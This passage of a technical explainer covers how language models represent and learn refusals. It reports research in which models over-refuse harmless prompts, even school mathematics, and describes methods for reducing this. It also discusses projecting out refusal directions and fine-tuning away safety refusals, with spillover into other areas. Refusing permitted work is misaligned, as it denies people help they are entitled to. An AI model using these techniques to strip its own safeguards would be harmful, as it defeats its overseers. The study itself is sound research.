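The harmfulness direction also needs careful interpretation, because *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the token ending an instruction explained the readings along such a direction in 71 of 75 training runs. This objection applies less to the question about cakes and bombs, since a direction that recorded only how requests end should not change a model's answers about danger.

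According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions varied more across categories of risk than refusal directions did. This suggests that models refuse different kinds of harm in similar ways, even though they represent them differently. The link between harmfulness and refusal also seems weak enough that a later method, *HARC* (2026), trains models to strengthen it.

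### How detecting harm can block an answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traced one way the two can interact. The researchers asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting.

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When the researchers began each question with a statement that the user intended to cause harm, the model answered 62 correctly (48.1%), about what guessing would produce. A model that consistently chose the wrong answer would have scored close to zero.

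The model had usually identified the right answer. In 93% of cases, an internal feature for correct answers still responded more strongly to the right choice than to the wrong one. The problem arose in how attention matches queries with keys. Normally, a query feature for needing an answer matches a key feature for the correct answer, so the model attends to that choice. When the user had stated a harmful purpose, a query feature that the researchers called "refuse and redirect" combined with key features for harm and reduced attention to the tokens carrying them.

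We can write a simplified version as

attention score = match with the question − harm reading × refusal reading

Suppose the right answer has a match of 5 and a harm reading of 2, the wrong answer has a match of 2 and a harm reading of 0, and the refusal reading is 2. The right answer scores 5 − 2 × 2 = 1 and the wrong one scores 2 − 0 × 2 = 2, so attention favours the wrong answer. If the refusal reading falls to zero, the scores become 5 and 2, and attention favours the right answer. The harm and refusal features can be separate and still affect the result together, because the attention score depends on their product.

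Weakening the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%, and making the wrong answer look more harmful restored it to 81%. Both results fit the formula. The formula also predicts that weakening the harm feature on the right answer should help, but this didn't reliably work. The researchers suggest that the model may detect harm through many features across many layers, and that their feature dictionary may have missed some.

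The refuse-and-redirect feature also interacted similarly with features for medical symptoms, where the model advises users to see a doctor, and for requests to help with fraud, where the model offers a legitimate alternative. If the model uses the same feature in all these cases, changing that feature to improve medical answers could affect how the model responds to requests for help with fraud.

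### Eleven reasons not to answer

Most studies of refusal concern harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven came from safety tests and dealt with subjects such as crime, hate speech and professional advice that a chatbot is not qualified to give. The other four covered requests that were incomplete, impossible to answer with certainty, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to the model as though it were human.

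Cosines between the 11 directions in Gemma were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Five of the kinds show the pattern:

| | Crime | Hate speech | Professional advice | Beyond abilities | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Professional advice | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Beyond abilities | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.63 |
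| Incomplete | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1 |

The safety directions form one group, and the directions for requests that the model can't properly answer form another. These differences are larger than sampling error would produce, since the cosines averaged about 0.97 to 0.99 when Joad and colleagues recalculated the direction for one kind of refusal with new samples. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses had another direction, with a cosine of about 0.1 to the usual refusal direction.

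The overlap is harder to interpret than the differences because ten of the 11 directions share the same pool of harmless requests. As in the earlier example of violence and privacy, sharing a pool can produce a cosine of 0.5 between unrelated categories.

The researchers also checked whether the directions reflected only the subject of the requests. Each of the 11 kinds of request covered many subjects, and all included politics and law. The researchers then rewrote requests to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, and calculated new directions. When they rewrote safety requests as requests for things the model couldn't do, steering made Gemma cite its own limitations in 26 of 50 refusals, up from 6. Three other rewrites had smaller effects of the kind expected, and two had none. The directions therefore seem to depend partly on the reason for refusing.

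### Different directions, nearly the same trade-off

Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction and tested them on the same 200 requests, half of which a model should refuse and half of which were harmless. Strong steering along nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything. This alone is weak evidence that the directions do the same thing, since any vector that makes a model refuse everything would give the same result.

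The results at moderate strengths are more informative. Steering Gemma along the crime direction made it refuse 98% of the requests it should refuse and 66% of the harmless ones. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, the researchers had to steer more strongly to reach the same 66%, and the model then refused all the requests it should refuse. The choice of direction affected how strongly they had to steer the model, but made little difference to how many harmless requests it refused along with the harmful ones. The researchers did not break these results down by subject, so a crime direction might still affect requests about crime before others.

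The directions had clearer effects on the reasons that models gave. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for requests beyond its abilities, all of its refusals cited its own limitations, even though the test requests were harmful. The direction for incomplete requests made it treat 76% of the test requests as unclear. Depending on the direction, a model asked how to steal money from an old lady could reply that it didn't understand, that it had no body or that stealing was wrong. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced refusals about safety.

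### A shared core and specialised latents

To explain these results, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for latents that were active more often when a model refused a harmful request than when it answered a harmless one. For each of the 11 kinds, they listed the 1,000 latents with the largest differences. In a middle layer of Gemma, 893 latents appeared on all 11 lists. Two lists of 1,000 drawn at random from that layer's 16,384 latents would share about 61.

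The size of this shared core depends on how long the lists are, and they may include many latents that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones. A more selective test used only the top ten latents for each kind. Steering Gemma and Llama with the average direction of these latents again increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, while steering with random latents had much weaker effects.

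An AI model labelled each latent based on the texts that activated it most. Some widely shared latents responded to harmful content or disinformation, while the specialised ones responded to requests for drawings, exact predictions or threatening messages. The labels depended on which texts the labelling model was given. It labelled one latent as relating to harmful public messages when given texts from a mixed dataset, but to unsupported media when given requests beyond a model's abilities.

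We can write the direction for each kind of refusal as

direction = 0.71 × shared core + 0.71 × specialised part

where the shared core and all the specialised parts are perpendicular and have length 1. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, which is typical of Joad and colleagues' results. Adding 10 units of any direction also adds about 7 units of the core. If the core determines whether the model refuses and the specialised part affects what it says, different directions will produce similar numbers of refusals but different explanations.

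Projecting out a direction would be more specific than steering along it. If a request about hate speech activates the hate speech direction by 10, its core reading is about 7.1. Projecting out the direction for incomplete requests would lower that reading to about 3.5, which might still be enough for a refusal. This helps explain how steering along either direction could cause both kinds of refusal, while projecting out one direction might leave refusals of the other kind in place.

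Experiments only partly agree on whether refusal is one direction or many. After Joad and colleagues projected a safety direction out of Gemma, the model refused at most 15% of the requests it had previously refused in any safety category, but still refused 34% to 45% of those in each of the four other categories. Directions based on one kind of request usually had little effect on Gemma's refusals overall. But of two directions based on the same safety dataset, one turned 2% of the model's refusals into answers and the other turned 76%. A weak effect may therefore result from how researchers estimated the direction, so it is poor evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for that kind of request.

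The same arithmetic can explain why Arditi and colleagues found one direction. If we average 11 directions of this form, the shared core stays at 0.71, while each specialised part shrinks to 0.71 / 11 = 0.06, so the average has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the core. Mixing many kinds of harmful request would therefore hide most of the differences between them.

### Questions without answers

A model may fail to use the shared refusal mechanism even when it has good reason not to answer a question. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied mathematics and programming questions with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. Models sometimes answer these questions anyway.

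In 11 open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction distinguished unanswerable questions from similar answerable ones. Its average score was 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Its average cosine similarity with the direction for refusing harmful requests was only 0.087. Comparing whole activations gave 0.24, but about four-fifths of that came from features that answerable questions also have, such as topic and format.

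Adding the recognition direction could make models point out that a question was invalid. In the ten strongest results out of 24, it changed behaviour by 33 to 52 percentage points more than a random direction did. But it hardly ever produced standard refusals such as "I cannot", which rose by at most six points where Du and Hu could measure them. The models therefore seem to handle impossible questions largely separately from harmful ones, at least in mathematics and programming.

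Safety training doesn't seem to have caused this separation. Du and Hu compared six instruction-trained models with base models that had only been pretrained. The direction for recognising that a question is impossible was already nearly perpendicular to the later refusal direction before developers taught the models to refuse. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.037 higher in the instruction-trained models, and the largest increase was 0.110.

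Other reasons for not answering do affect one another despite low cosines between their directions. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared ambiguous questions, questions about things the model couldn't know, and harmful requests. They built matched pairs from templates, so that "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" was ambiguous but the same question about "the 2006 film" was not. The matching avoids many differences in wording within each pair, and each kind of request has its own set of answerable examples.

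In Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues found cosines of 0.09 to 0.19 between the directions for harmful requests, unknown subjects and ambiguity. These are lower than most of Joad and colleagues' results, but about five to ten times the typical value for random directions in a space of that size. Changing the ambiguity direction affected how the model responded to unknown subjects but not to harmful requests. Changing either the safety direction or the unknown-subject direction affected responses to both of the other kinds of prompt. In one case, weakening the safety direction made the model invent an actress who had played a fictional character, when it had previously expressed uncertainty. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, so the exact pattern may not be general.

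### Many reasons, partly shared machinery

These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the reasons for refusing from the process that turns a reason into a refusal. Models represent many reasons, including different kinds of harm, missing information and their own limitations. Some of these activate shared features that make refusal more likely, such as Anthropic's refuse-and-redirect feature or the core latents in Gemma. Other reasons have weaker connections to refusal, as Du and Hu found for impossible questions. Other features affect whether the reply mentions danger, confusion or inability.

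The single direction that Arditi and colleagues found probably reflects the shared part of this process. Wollschläger and colleagues found several nearly independent directions that also controlled refusal, so the single direction need not correspond to a single mechanism. It is also unclear what the shared part represents. It could be a decision to decline, a tendency to produce negative words, or a more general difference between ordinary requests and those that call for caution. Different experiments, mostly on different models, support different possibilities.

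In the earlier example of explosives and privacy, refusal rates for explosives alone could not show whether a developer had changed one reason for refusing or the shared refusal mechanism. A test like Zhao and colleagues' question about cakes and bombs could help by checking whether the model still judges requests about explosives to be harmful even though it now answers them.

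## Why does training a model to refuse one thing make it refuse similar things?

Training a model to refuse one request changes the weights it uses to process every request, so it becomes more likely to refuse others that depend on those weights in a similar way. A model can learn to refuse both requests with harmful intent and requests with alarming wording, even if it represents the two separately.

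### One training step on two prompts

Suppose a very simple model describes each prompt with two numbers, one for alarming wording and one for harmful intent. A harmful prompt is x = (1, 1). A harmless look-alike, such as the question about killing a Python process, is x′ = (1, 0). The model has one weight for each number and calculates

refusal score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

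Both weights start at zero, so the model refuses either prompt with a probability of 0.50.

We now train the model to refuse the harmful prompt, using gradient descent on the error −ln P(refuse). A gradient lists how sensitive an output is to each weight, and for this score it is simply the prompt itself. With a step size of 1, the update is

new weights = old weights + (1 − P(refuse)) × x = (0, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

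The harmful prompt now scores 1, so its refusal probability rises to 0.73. The look-alike scores 0.5, and its refusal probability rises to 0.62 even though the model never trained on it. The look-alike's score rose by 0.5 × (x · x′) = 0.5 × 1, while the harmful prompt's score rose by 0.5 × (x · x) = 0.5 × 2. A prompt with neither feature would keep a refusal probability of 0.50.

The two concepts are perfectly separable in this model because they lie on perpendicular axes, and a probe that reads the second number would always distinguish the two prompts. Refusal still spills over because the training example contains both features, and nothing in it indicates that the intent was the reason to refuse. The update therefore ties refusal to the wording as strongly as to the intent.

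A counterexample supplies the missing information. If we also train the model to answer the look-alike, that prompt contributes −0.5 × (1, 0), and the combined update is

(0.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0) = (0, 0.5)

The changes to the shared weight cancel, so the look-alike's probability of refusal stays at 0.50. The harmful prompt's probability rises to 0.62, a smaller increase than before because the wording no longer contributes. After a second step on both prompts, the probabilities are 0.68 for the harmful prompt and 0.47 for the look-alike, and further training would keep moving them apart.

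### The same calculation in a language model

For any model trained by gradient descent, a small step on x changes an output for x′ by approximately

step size × error on x × (gradient for x′ · gradient for x)

In a language model, the gradients have billions of entries and depend on how the whole network processes each prompt. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used a version of this formula, developed by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, to study refusals. A language model scores every possible next token, so the single dot product becomes a table, K(x′, x). Each entry gives the effect that raising one token's score after x has on another token's score after x′. Leaving out smaller terms, the formula is

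change in log-probabilities for x′ ≈ −step size × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

G is the gradient of the error with respect to the token scores, for prompt x and target reply y. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines how much of the effect of training on x carries over to x′. Lu and colleagues applied the formula only to the first token of each reply, because earlier work suggests that token largely determines whether a model refuses.

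### Refusals that rise together

Lu and colleagues trained the pretrained versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful replies and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Afterwards, the two larger models replied safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest to about three-quarters. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The refusal rates for both kinds of prompts rose together during training.

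The researchers followed three prompts more closely by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. The prompts were about how to eliminate jobs at a company, how to terminate disliked people, and what happens when a hurricane forms. The refusal probabilities for the first two moved together in all three models. In the smallest model, the refusal probability also reached about 10% for ordinary prompts early in training, even though the model still answered them. The sum's changes over time are more reliable than its exact level, because the list includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with" and so counts some replies twice.

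These results fit the formula, but a general increase in caution would also raise the two refusal rates together. Researchers have to measure the gradients to test the formula's explanation.

### How similar are the gradients?

Lu and colleagues compared 25 harmful prompts and 25 look-alikes from *XSTest* with 25 ordinary prompts. They measured the size of each table K(x′, x) as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then divided it by the size of K(x′, x′). In the two-number example, this ratio is 1/1 = 1 for the look-alike, so for the same error, training on the harmful prompt moves the look-alike's score as far as training on the look-alike itself would.

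The measured similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high and changed little during safety training. The models therefore learned to refuse without learning to treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

This measurement has some weaknesses. The safe and unsafe prompts in *XSTest* deliberately share wording that the ordinary prompts lack. The spillover should also depend on how similar the look-alikes are to the harmful prompts used for training, which came from a different dataset. One result also fits the explanation poorly. Look-alikes were more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another, so the 20,000 helpful examples should have pushed the models strongly towards answering look-alikes. Lu and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from imperfections in pretraining.

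The size of the table also hides the direction of the effect. Two prompts could have a large K because training on one makes refusing the other *less* likely. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, dealt with this by giving each look-alike two possible replies, one helpful and one a refusal. They then predicted how an average training step on harmful prompts would change

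margin = ln P(refusal) − ln P(helpful reply)

The predicted change in the margin is the step size times the dot product of the harmful gradient with the difference between the look-alike's two gradients (refusal minus helpful). If the harmful gradient has a larger dot product with the refusal gradient than with the helpful one, the margin should rise.

The researchers found most of the harmful gradient lay in ten directions. For 70% to 84% of the look-alikes, depending on the model and the stage of training, the effect within those directions favoured refusal and outweighed everything else, even though these look-alikes were not used in training. But when the researchers took the step and measured the margins, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was only 0.24 to 0.37. So the formula gives the expected direction of change for most look-alikes but does not reliably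 identify which will change most. Chen and colleagues also say gradient similarity need not be the only cause of over-refusal.

Giving refusals less weight in training does not solve the problem, because it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful prompts as well as harmless look-alikes. When Chen and colleagues halved the weight of the harmful examples for Llama 2 7B, compliance with look-alikes rose from 92% to 97% on one test and did not change on another. On two tests of harmful prompts, safe replies fell from 96% to 86% and from 98% to 88%.

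### Moving activations apart before safety training

If gradient similarity causes the spillover, reducing it beforehand should help. Lu and colleagues tried to do this by changing activations, which are much easier to work with than gradients. They offer a proposition to connect the two. If h and h′ are the activations for two prompts at a chosen layer and the later layers are frozen, then

size of K(x′, x) ≤ c × h′ᵀQh + a small error

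Q is a matrix that weights the activations, so h′ᵀQh is a weighted dot product, and c limits how strongly the later layers can respond to the activation. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The output is not too sensitive to the activation at the chosen layer.
- The gradients of the earlier layers are approximately a linear function of that activation.
- The later layers are frozen or barely change.
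- The effect of the later layers' own weights on the output has a fixed limit.

The two prompts from the first example show where the proof fails. Their gradients have lengths of 1.41 and 1, so the product of the lengths is 1.41. The average of the squared lengths is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and the dot product is 1. The product and the dot product are both at most 1.5, as the proof shows, but its conclusion that the product is at most the dot product is false, because 1.41 is greater than 1.

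The inequality itself can't be true in general either, because the right-hand side can be well below zero when two activations point in opposite directions, and the size of a table is never negative. The proposition therefore only motivates the method, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

The added stage used the 250 safe prompts from *XSTest* and 500 harmful prompts. At a middle layer, it pulled activations from the same group together and pushed activations from different groups apart, with the strongest push on pairs that were still too similar. This is a form of contrastive learning. It took under a minute, and the researchers then ran the same safety training as before. They also tested a simpler alternative, which added the *XSTest* prompts to the ordinary safety training as counterexamples. The results, in percentages, were:

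| Model | Training | Answers to *XSTest* look-alikes | Answers to OR-Bench look-alikes | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Standard | 73 | 72 | 72 |
| | With counterexamples | 75 | 69 | 77 |
| | Contrastive stage first | 98 | 83 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 66 | 34 | 95 |
| | With counterexamples | 74 | 53 | 95 |
| | Contrastive stage first | 93 | 71 | 94 |
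| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 79 | 59 | 93 |
| | With counterexamples | 84 | 59 | 91 |
| | Contrastive stage first | 93 | 85 | 91 |

The contrastive stage reduced over-refusal in all three models with little or no loss of safety. But it lowered Llama 3's score on a set of difficult science questions from 56% to 51%, and an AI judge preferred the two larger models' replies to those from standard training only about 46% of the time.

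The counterexamples helped less than the two-number example might suggest, perhaps partly because there were only 250 of them for 1,000 refusals. At that ratio, the first step in the example would cancel only a quarter of the shared weight.

### What XSTest and OR-Bench can show

The *XSTest* scores after the contrastive stage are not a fair test, because Lu and colleagues used the same 250 prompts for training and testing, an overlap they acknowledge. The gradient similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes fell substantially after that stage, but those look-alikes came from *XSTest* too. A model could achieve both results by learning to recognise those particular prompts.

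The four other tests of over-refusal are better evidence. The contrastive stage improved every score on them, by 3 to 37 percentage points. The largest gains were in the two larger models on OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024. The full test contains about 80,000 prompts, written by a language model to sound harmful and checked by other models. Researchers often use only a subset of the hardest ones, and Lu and colleagues used 1,319.

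People wrote and checked XSTest by hand, so its labels are more reliable than OR-Bench's. But it has only 250 prompts, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about five points either way, and the improvement from 73% to 75% in the table could easily be chance. OR-Bench gives more precise scores, but no person checked each prompt, so some of its "harmless" prompts may deserve a refusal. A model with a perfect score might therefore have become too permissive.

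The scoring method also matters. Lu and colleagues searched replies for typical refusal phrases, which can miss evasive answers. When they checked the smallest model with two AI judges, its OR-Bench result still improved, from 70% to 80% with one judge and from 65% to 80% with the other.

Chen and colleagues later retested the contrastive stage on three older chat models, with less favourable results. It produced less over-refusal than plain fine-tuning in only seven of 15 comparisons, although it did better on OR-Bench in all three models. Plain fine-tuning was a stronger baseline in this test because it included look-alikes with helpful replies. The models had also already learned to refuse before the experiment began. Chen and colleagues were comparing the contrastive stage with their own method, which changes the gradients directly.

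### Why ordinary examples do not cancel the spillover

When developers train a model to refuse certain requests, they usually also train it on ordinary requests with helpful replies. These examples, called a retain set, are meant to keep its other behaviour unchanged. Lu and colleagues used a retain set of 20,000 ordinary instructions, but the models still refused many requests that only resembled the ones they were trained to refuse.

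We can see why by adding a third number to every prompt in the simple model. This number is always 1 and represents what all requests have in common. The harmful prompt becomes (1, 1, 1), the look-alike (1, 0, 1) and an ordinary prompt (0, 0, 1). One training step towards refusing the harmful prompt gives weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The refusal probabilities are then 0.82 for the harmful prompt, 0.73 for the look-alike and 0.62 for the ordinary prompt.

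If we also train the model to answer the ordinary prompt, the weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the three probabilities become 0.73, 0.62 and 0.50. The ordinary example removes the general tendency to refuse but does not change the weight on alarming wording. Thousands more ordinary examples would not change that weight either, because none of them contains alarming wording.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in language models. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then reworded each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time.

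Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything declined 2% to 4% of these prompts. After training on refusals and ordinary examples together, it refused 71% of the closest versions and 45% of the most distant ones. The training refusals were the same throughout, so the difference came from the test prompts. After training on refusals alone, the model refused 96% to 100% of prompts at every distance. The simple model behaves similarly when nothing counteracts the weight that all prompts share.

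Xue and colleagues then used the harmless versions as counterexamples. They compared 248 of them with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The percentages of harmless prompts that the model refused were:

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 close counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 5 | 57 | 21 |
| School mathematics | 0 | 96 | 1 |
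| OR-Bench, difficult prompts | 17 | 99.9 | 59 |

The close counterexamples worked much better, but they also made refusals of harmful prompts slightly less reliable. On one test, the share of harmful prompts that the model answered rose from 1.4% to 8%. The same thing happens in the simple model, where the counterexample reduced the first increase for the harmful prompt from 0.73 to 0.62.

The training settings may have exaggerated the improvement by making ordinary examples look less useful than they usually are. Refusing 96% of school mathematics problems is an unusual failure, and the simple model predicts that ordinary examples should prevent it. Lu and colleagues' models, which were also trained on Alpaca, showed no such collapse. The result on OR-Bench is closer to what the theory predicts, because those prompts contain alarming wording that ordinary examples lack.

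### Does repetitive refusal text cause over-refusal?

Another explanation concerns the replies in the training data. Refusals often use the same few phrases, so a model may learn to produce an apology too readily. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured this repetition with token entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of the text that each token makes up. If the text used only one token, the entropy would be 0. With a logarithm to base 2, two equally common tokens would give an entropy of 1, and four would give 2.

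Replies in three safety datasets had entropies of 9.18, 10.05 and 11.11, compared with 12.05 for general replies. If these are in bits, 9.18 corresponds to about 580 equally common tokens and 12.05 to about 4,240. Between 5% and 15% of two-token sequences were distinct in the safety data, compared with 21% in the general data. The paper's abstract gives only the figures for the most repetitive safety dataset, which makes the contrast look larger than it typically is.

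Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data. The false refusal rate on *XSTest* rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with only safety data. The main directions along which activations varied also moved away from those of the model trained without safety data.

This experiment doesn't isolate repetition, because a larger share of safety data means more harmful prompts and fewer helpful examples as well as more repeated phrases. Gradient similarity would predict the same increase. Repeated refusals in the safety data also can't explain why a model that wasn't trained on that data refused 63% of harmless prompts.

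The proposed remedy raises a further problem. Liu and colleagues argue that safety training concentrates the variation in activations along a few directions, and they describe their method as a penalty on this concentration. But the term they add to the training error is

−(variance along the top few directions) / (total variance)

The term is −0.6 if the top directions hold 60% of the variance and −0.9 if they hold 90%. Because training reduces the total error, this term pushes more of the variance into those directions. One passage of the paper describes this effect, but the abstract describes the opposite.

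The method still worked well in the paper's tests. The share of harmless *XSTest* prompts that the model answered rose from 51% to 86%, scores for handling harmful prompts improved, and general abilities hardly changed. But these results are weak evidence that concentrated variation causes over-refusal, because the formula as written should have made the problem worse. They also provide no evidence about repetition, because the method didn't change the refusal texts.

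### How could researchers tell the two explanations apart?

Spillover occurs even in the simple model, which has a probability of refusing but no reply text, so repeated phrases in the refusals aren't necessary for it. They could strengthen it, though. Suppose 100 refusals each push the weights by a distance of 1. The weights move a total distance of 100 if all the pushes are in the same direction, but only √100 = 10 if the pushes are perpendicular to each other. Repeated phrases should make the pushes more alike, and gradient similarity then determines which other prompts they affect.

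To test whether over-refusal comes mainly from repetitive refusals or from harmful training prompts that resemble the test prompts, a researcher could train four versions of a model on the same number of examples. Each version would combine harmful prompts that are either similar to the test prompts or very different from them with refusals that are either repetitive or varied. Varying the refusals would reduce over-refusal even with the same prompts if repetition were the main cause, but would help little if prompt similarity were. In that case, using less similar harmful prompts would help a lot.

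Chen and colleagues ran part of this comparison on gradients. They paired 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with the same refusals, and the same ordinary prompts with helpful replies. For each set, they calculated how much of the gradients lay in just ten directions. They repeated this after subtracting the average gradient, which removes the push that all the examples in a set share:

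| Prompts and replies | Share in ten directions | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Ordinary prompts, the same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Ordinary prompts, helpful replies | 29% | 24% |

Replacing helpful replies with refusals raised the share by 28 points, and replacing ordinary prompts with harmful ones raised it by another 21, so both seem to matter. After the subtraction, the replies raised the share by only 8 points and the prompts by 27, which suggests that repeated refusals mostly add one shared effect.

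The comparison is flawed, however, because the researchers took refusals from particular harmful prompts and assigned them to ordinary prompts at random. Mismatches, such as a refusal that mentions hacking after a request for a recipe, could have made the gradients more varied. The experiment also did not include harmful prompts with varied refusals, and it measured gradients without training a model on each set to see how often it over-refused.

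Xue and colleagues' rewording experiment provides some of the missing behavioural evidence. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 71% to 45%, which supports the idea that prompt similarity matters. If models had only learned to apologise too readily, they should have refused about equally often, however close the prompts were to the training data. Repetition may still explain part of the remaining 45%.

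### The training objective also matters

The training method can change how far refusal spreads, even when the harmful prompts are the same. Xue and colleagues trained the same version of Llama 3 on the same harmful prompts and ordinary examples, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that rewarded replies according to a rule. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 57% of general conversation prompts and 96% of school mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, it refused 7% and 0%. But it refused more than 98% of the difficult prompts from OR-Bench after either method.

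Reinforcement learning thus prevented refusals from spreading to unrelated requests but not to close look-alikes. Imitating repetitive refusals may cause the wider spread, while similarity between prompts causes the spread to look-alikes. But the reinforcement learning method also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which could also explain the result.

The training objective can also change the refusal direction. Researchers trained the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on the same 20,000 prompts in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on replies that included written reasoning, and preference training. In all three models, plain supervised fine-tuning and preference training produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning.

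Some of that difference may come from what each model is about to write. A model that has learned to reason first begins its reply with an explanation, while the others begin with an apology or an answer. Even so, a refusal direction found after one kind of training may not match the direction found after another, so a developer who changes the training method would need to measure the side effects again.

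## Why does removing one kind of refusal weaken others?

A company that defends computer networks may want a model to analyse malware and explain known software vulnerabilities. General assistants refuse some of these requests, so the company has a legitimate reason to train its own copy of a model to refuse fewer of them. But training a model to answer one kind of request can make it answer others too, including ones the company still wants it to refuse, such as requests for strangers' addresses or advice on hurting people. Similarly, training a model to refuse one kind of request can make it refuse harmless ones.

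Mushtaq and colleagues measured this in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each model against its refusals in one of two areas, cybersecurity or physical safety, and then tested it in all seven of the areas they track. For bias and toxicity, they counted replies that were not biased or toxic, because models often handle such questions by saying that the answer is unclear. For the other areas, they counted refusals. The results for Mistral, in percentages, were:

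| Area tested | Original model | Trained against cybersecurity refusals | Trained against safety refusals | Trained against safety refusals, with a retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 69.5 |
| Physical safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 94 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 18 |
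| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Training against cybersecurity refusals lowered safety refusals by 30 points but changed refusals in the other five areas by at most about six points. Training against safety refusals had much broader effects. It lowered the safety, cybersecurity and bias scores by 57 points each. It removed 61% of the model's safety refusals and 85% of its cybersecurity refusals, even though cybersecurity was not the target. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only about one point, so the model had not simply become less capable.

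Qwen showed a similar contrast. Training against cybersecurity refusals cut them from 93% to 10%, while safety refusals fell only from 98% to 91%. Training against safety refusals cut cybersecurity refusals to 13% and the bias score from 100% to 62%. A second method, which trained the models on replies that complied, produced much the same pattern of side effects.

The judge is told to count a harmless answer to a harmful question as a refusal, so a lower safety score can mean that a model has begun to give dangerous advice. For example, some of the safety questions ask whether to do something dangerous, such as putting a fork in a wall socket, and Qwen originally warned against it. In one failed attempt to reduce Qwen's refusals, the model still refused the fork question, but with a web server's "403 Forbidden" error instead of a warning.

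### Why a broad target might cause more spillover

A small example shows how training on one subject can change refusals on another. Suppose a model calculates

refusal score = 3 × harm + (topic weight) × topic − 1

and every topic weight starts at zero. A harmful request about malicious software has a harm reading of 1 and a topic reading of 1. It scores 2, so the model refuses it with a probability of 0.88.

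Now we train the model to answer such requests, keeping the constant fixed. Both readings are 1, so gradient descent lowers both weights equally. When each weight has fallen by 2, the request scores 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, and the model refuses it with probability 0.12. A harmful request about any other subject now scores 1 − 1 = 0, so its probability of refusal has dropped from 0.88 to 0.50, although we never trained the model on requests about other subjects.

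If the target covers four topics equally, every training example contains the harm reading, but each topic appears in only a quarter of them. The harm weight therefore falls four times as fast as each topic weight. By the time the target requests score −2, the harm weight has fallen by 3.2 and each topic weight by 0.8. Harmful requests outside the target then score −1.2, so the model refuses them with a probability of 0.23.

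This may be why training against safety refusals affected so many other areas. Mushtaq and colleagues took their cybersecurity requests from one benchmark but their safety requests from several general ones. If the safety requests had little in common besides being harmful, the training would mostly have changed how the models responded to harm in general.

### How much did retain sets restore?

Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the safety training with a retain set that contained refusals from the other areas and ordinary requests. In the small example, the added refusals would keep the harm weight near 3, so nearly all of the change would have to come from the topic weights.

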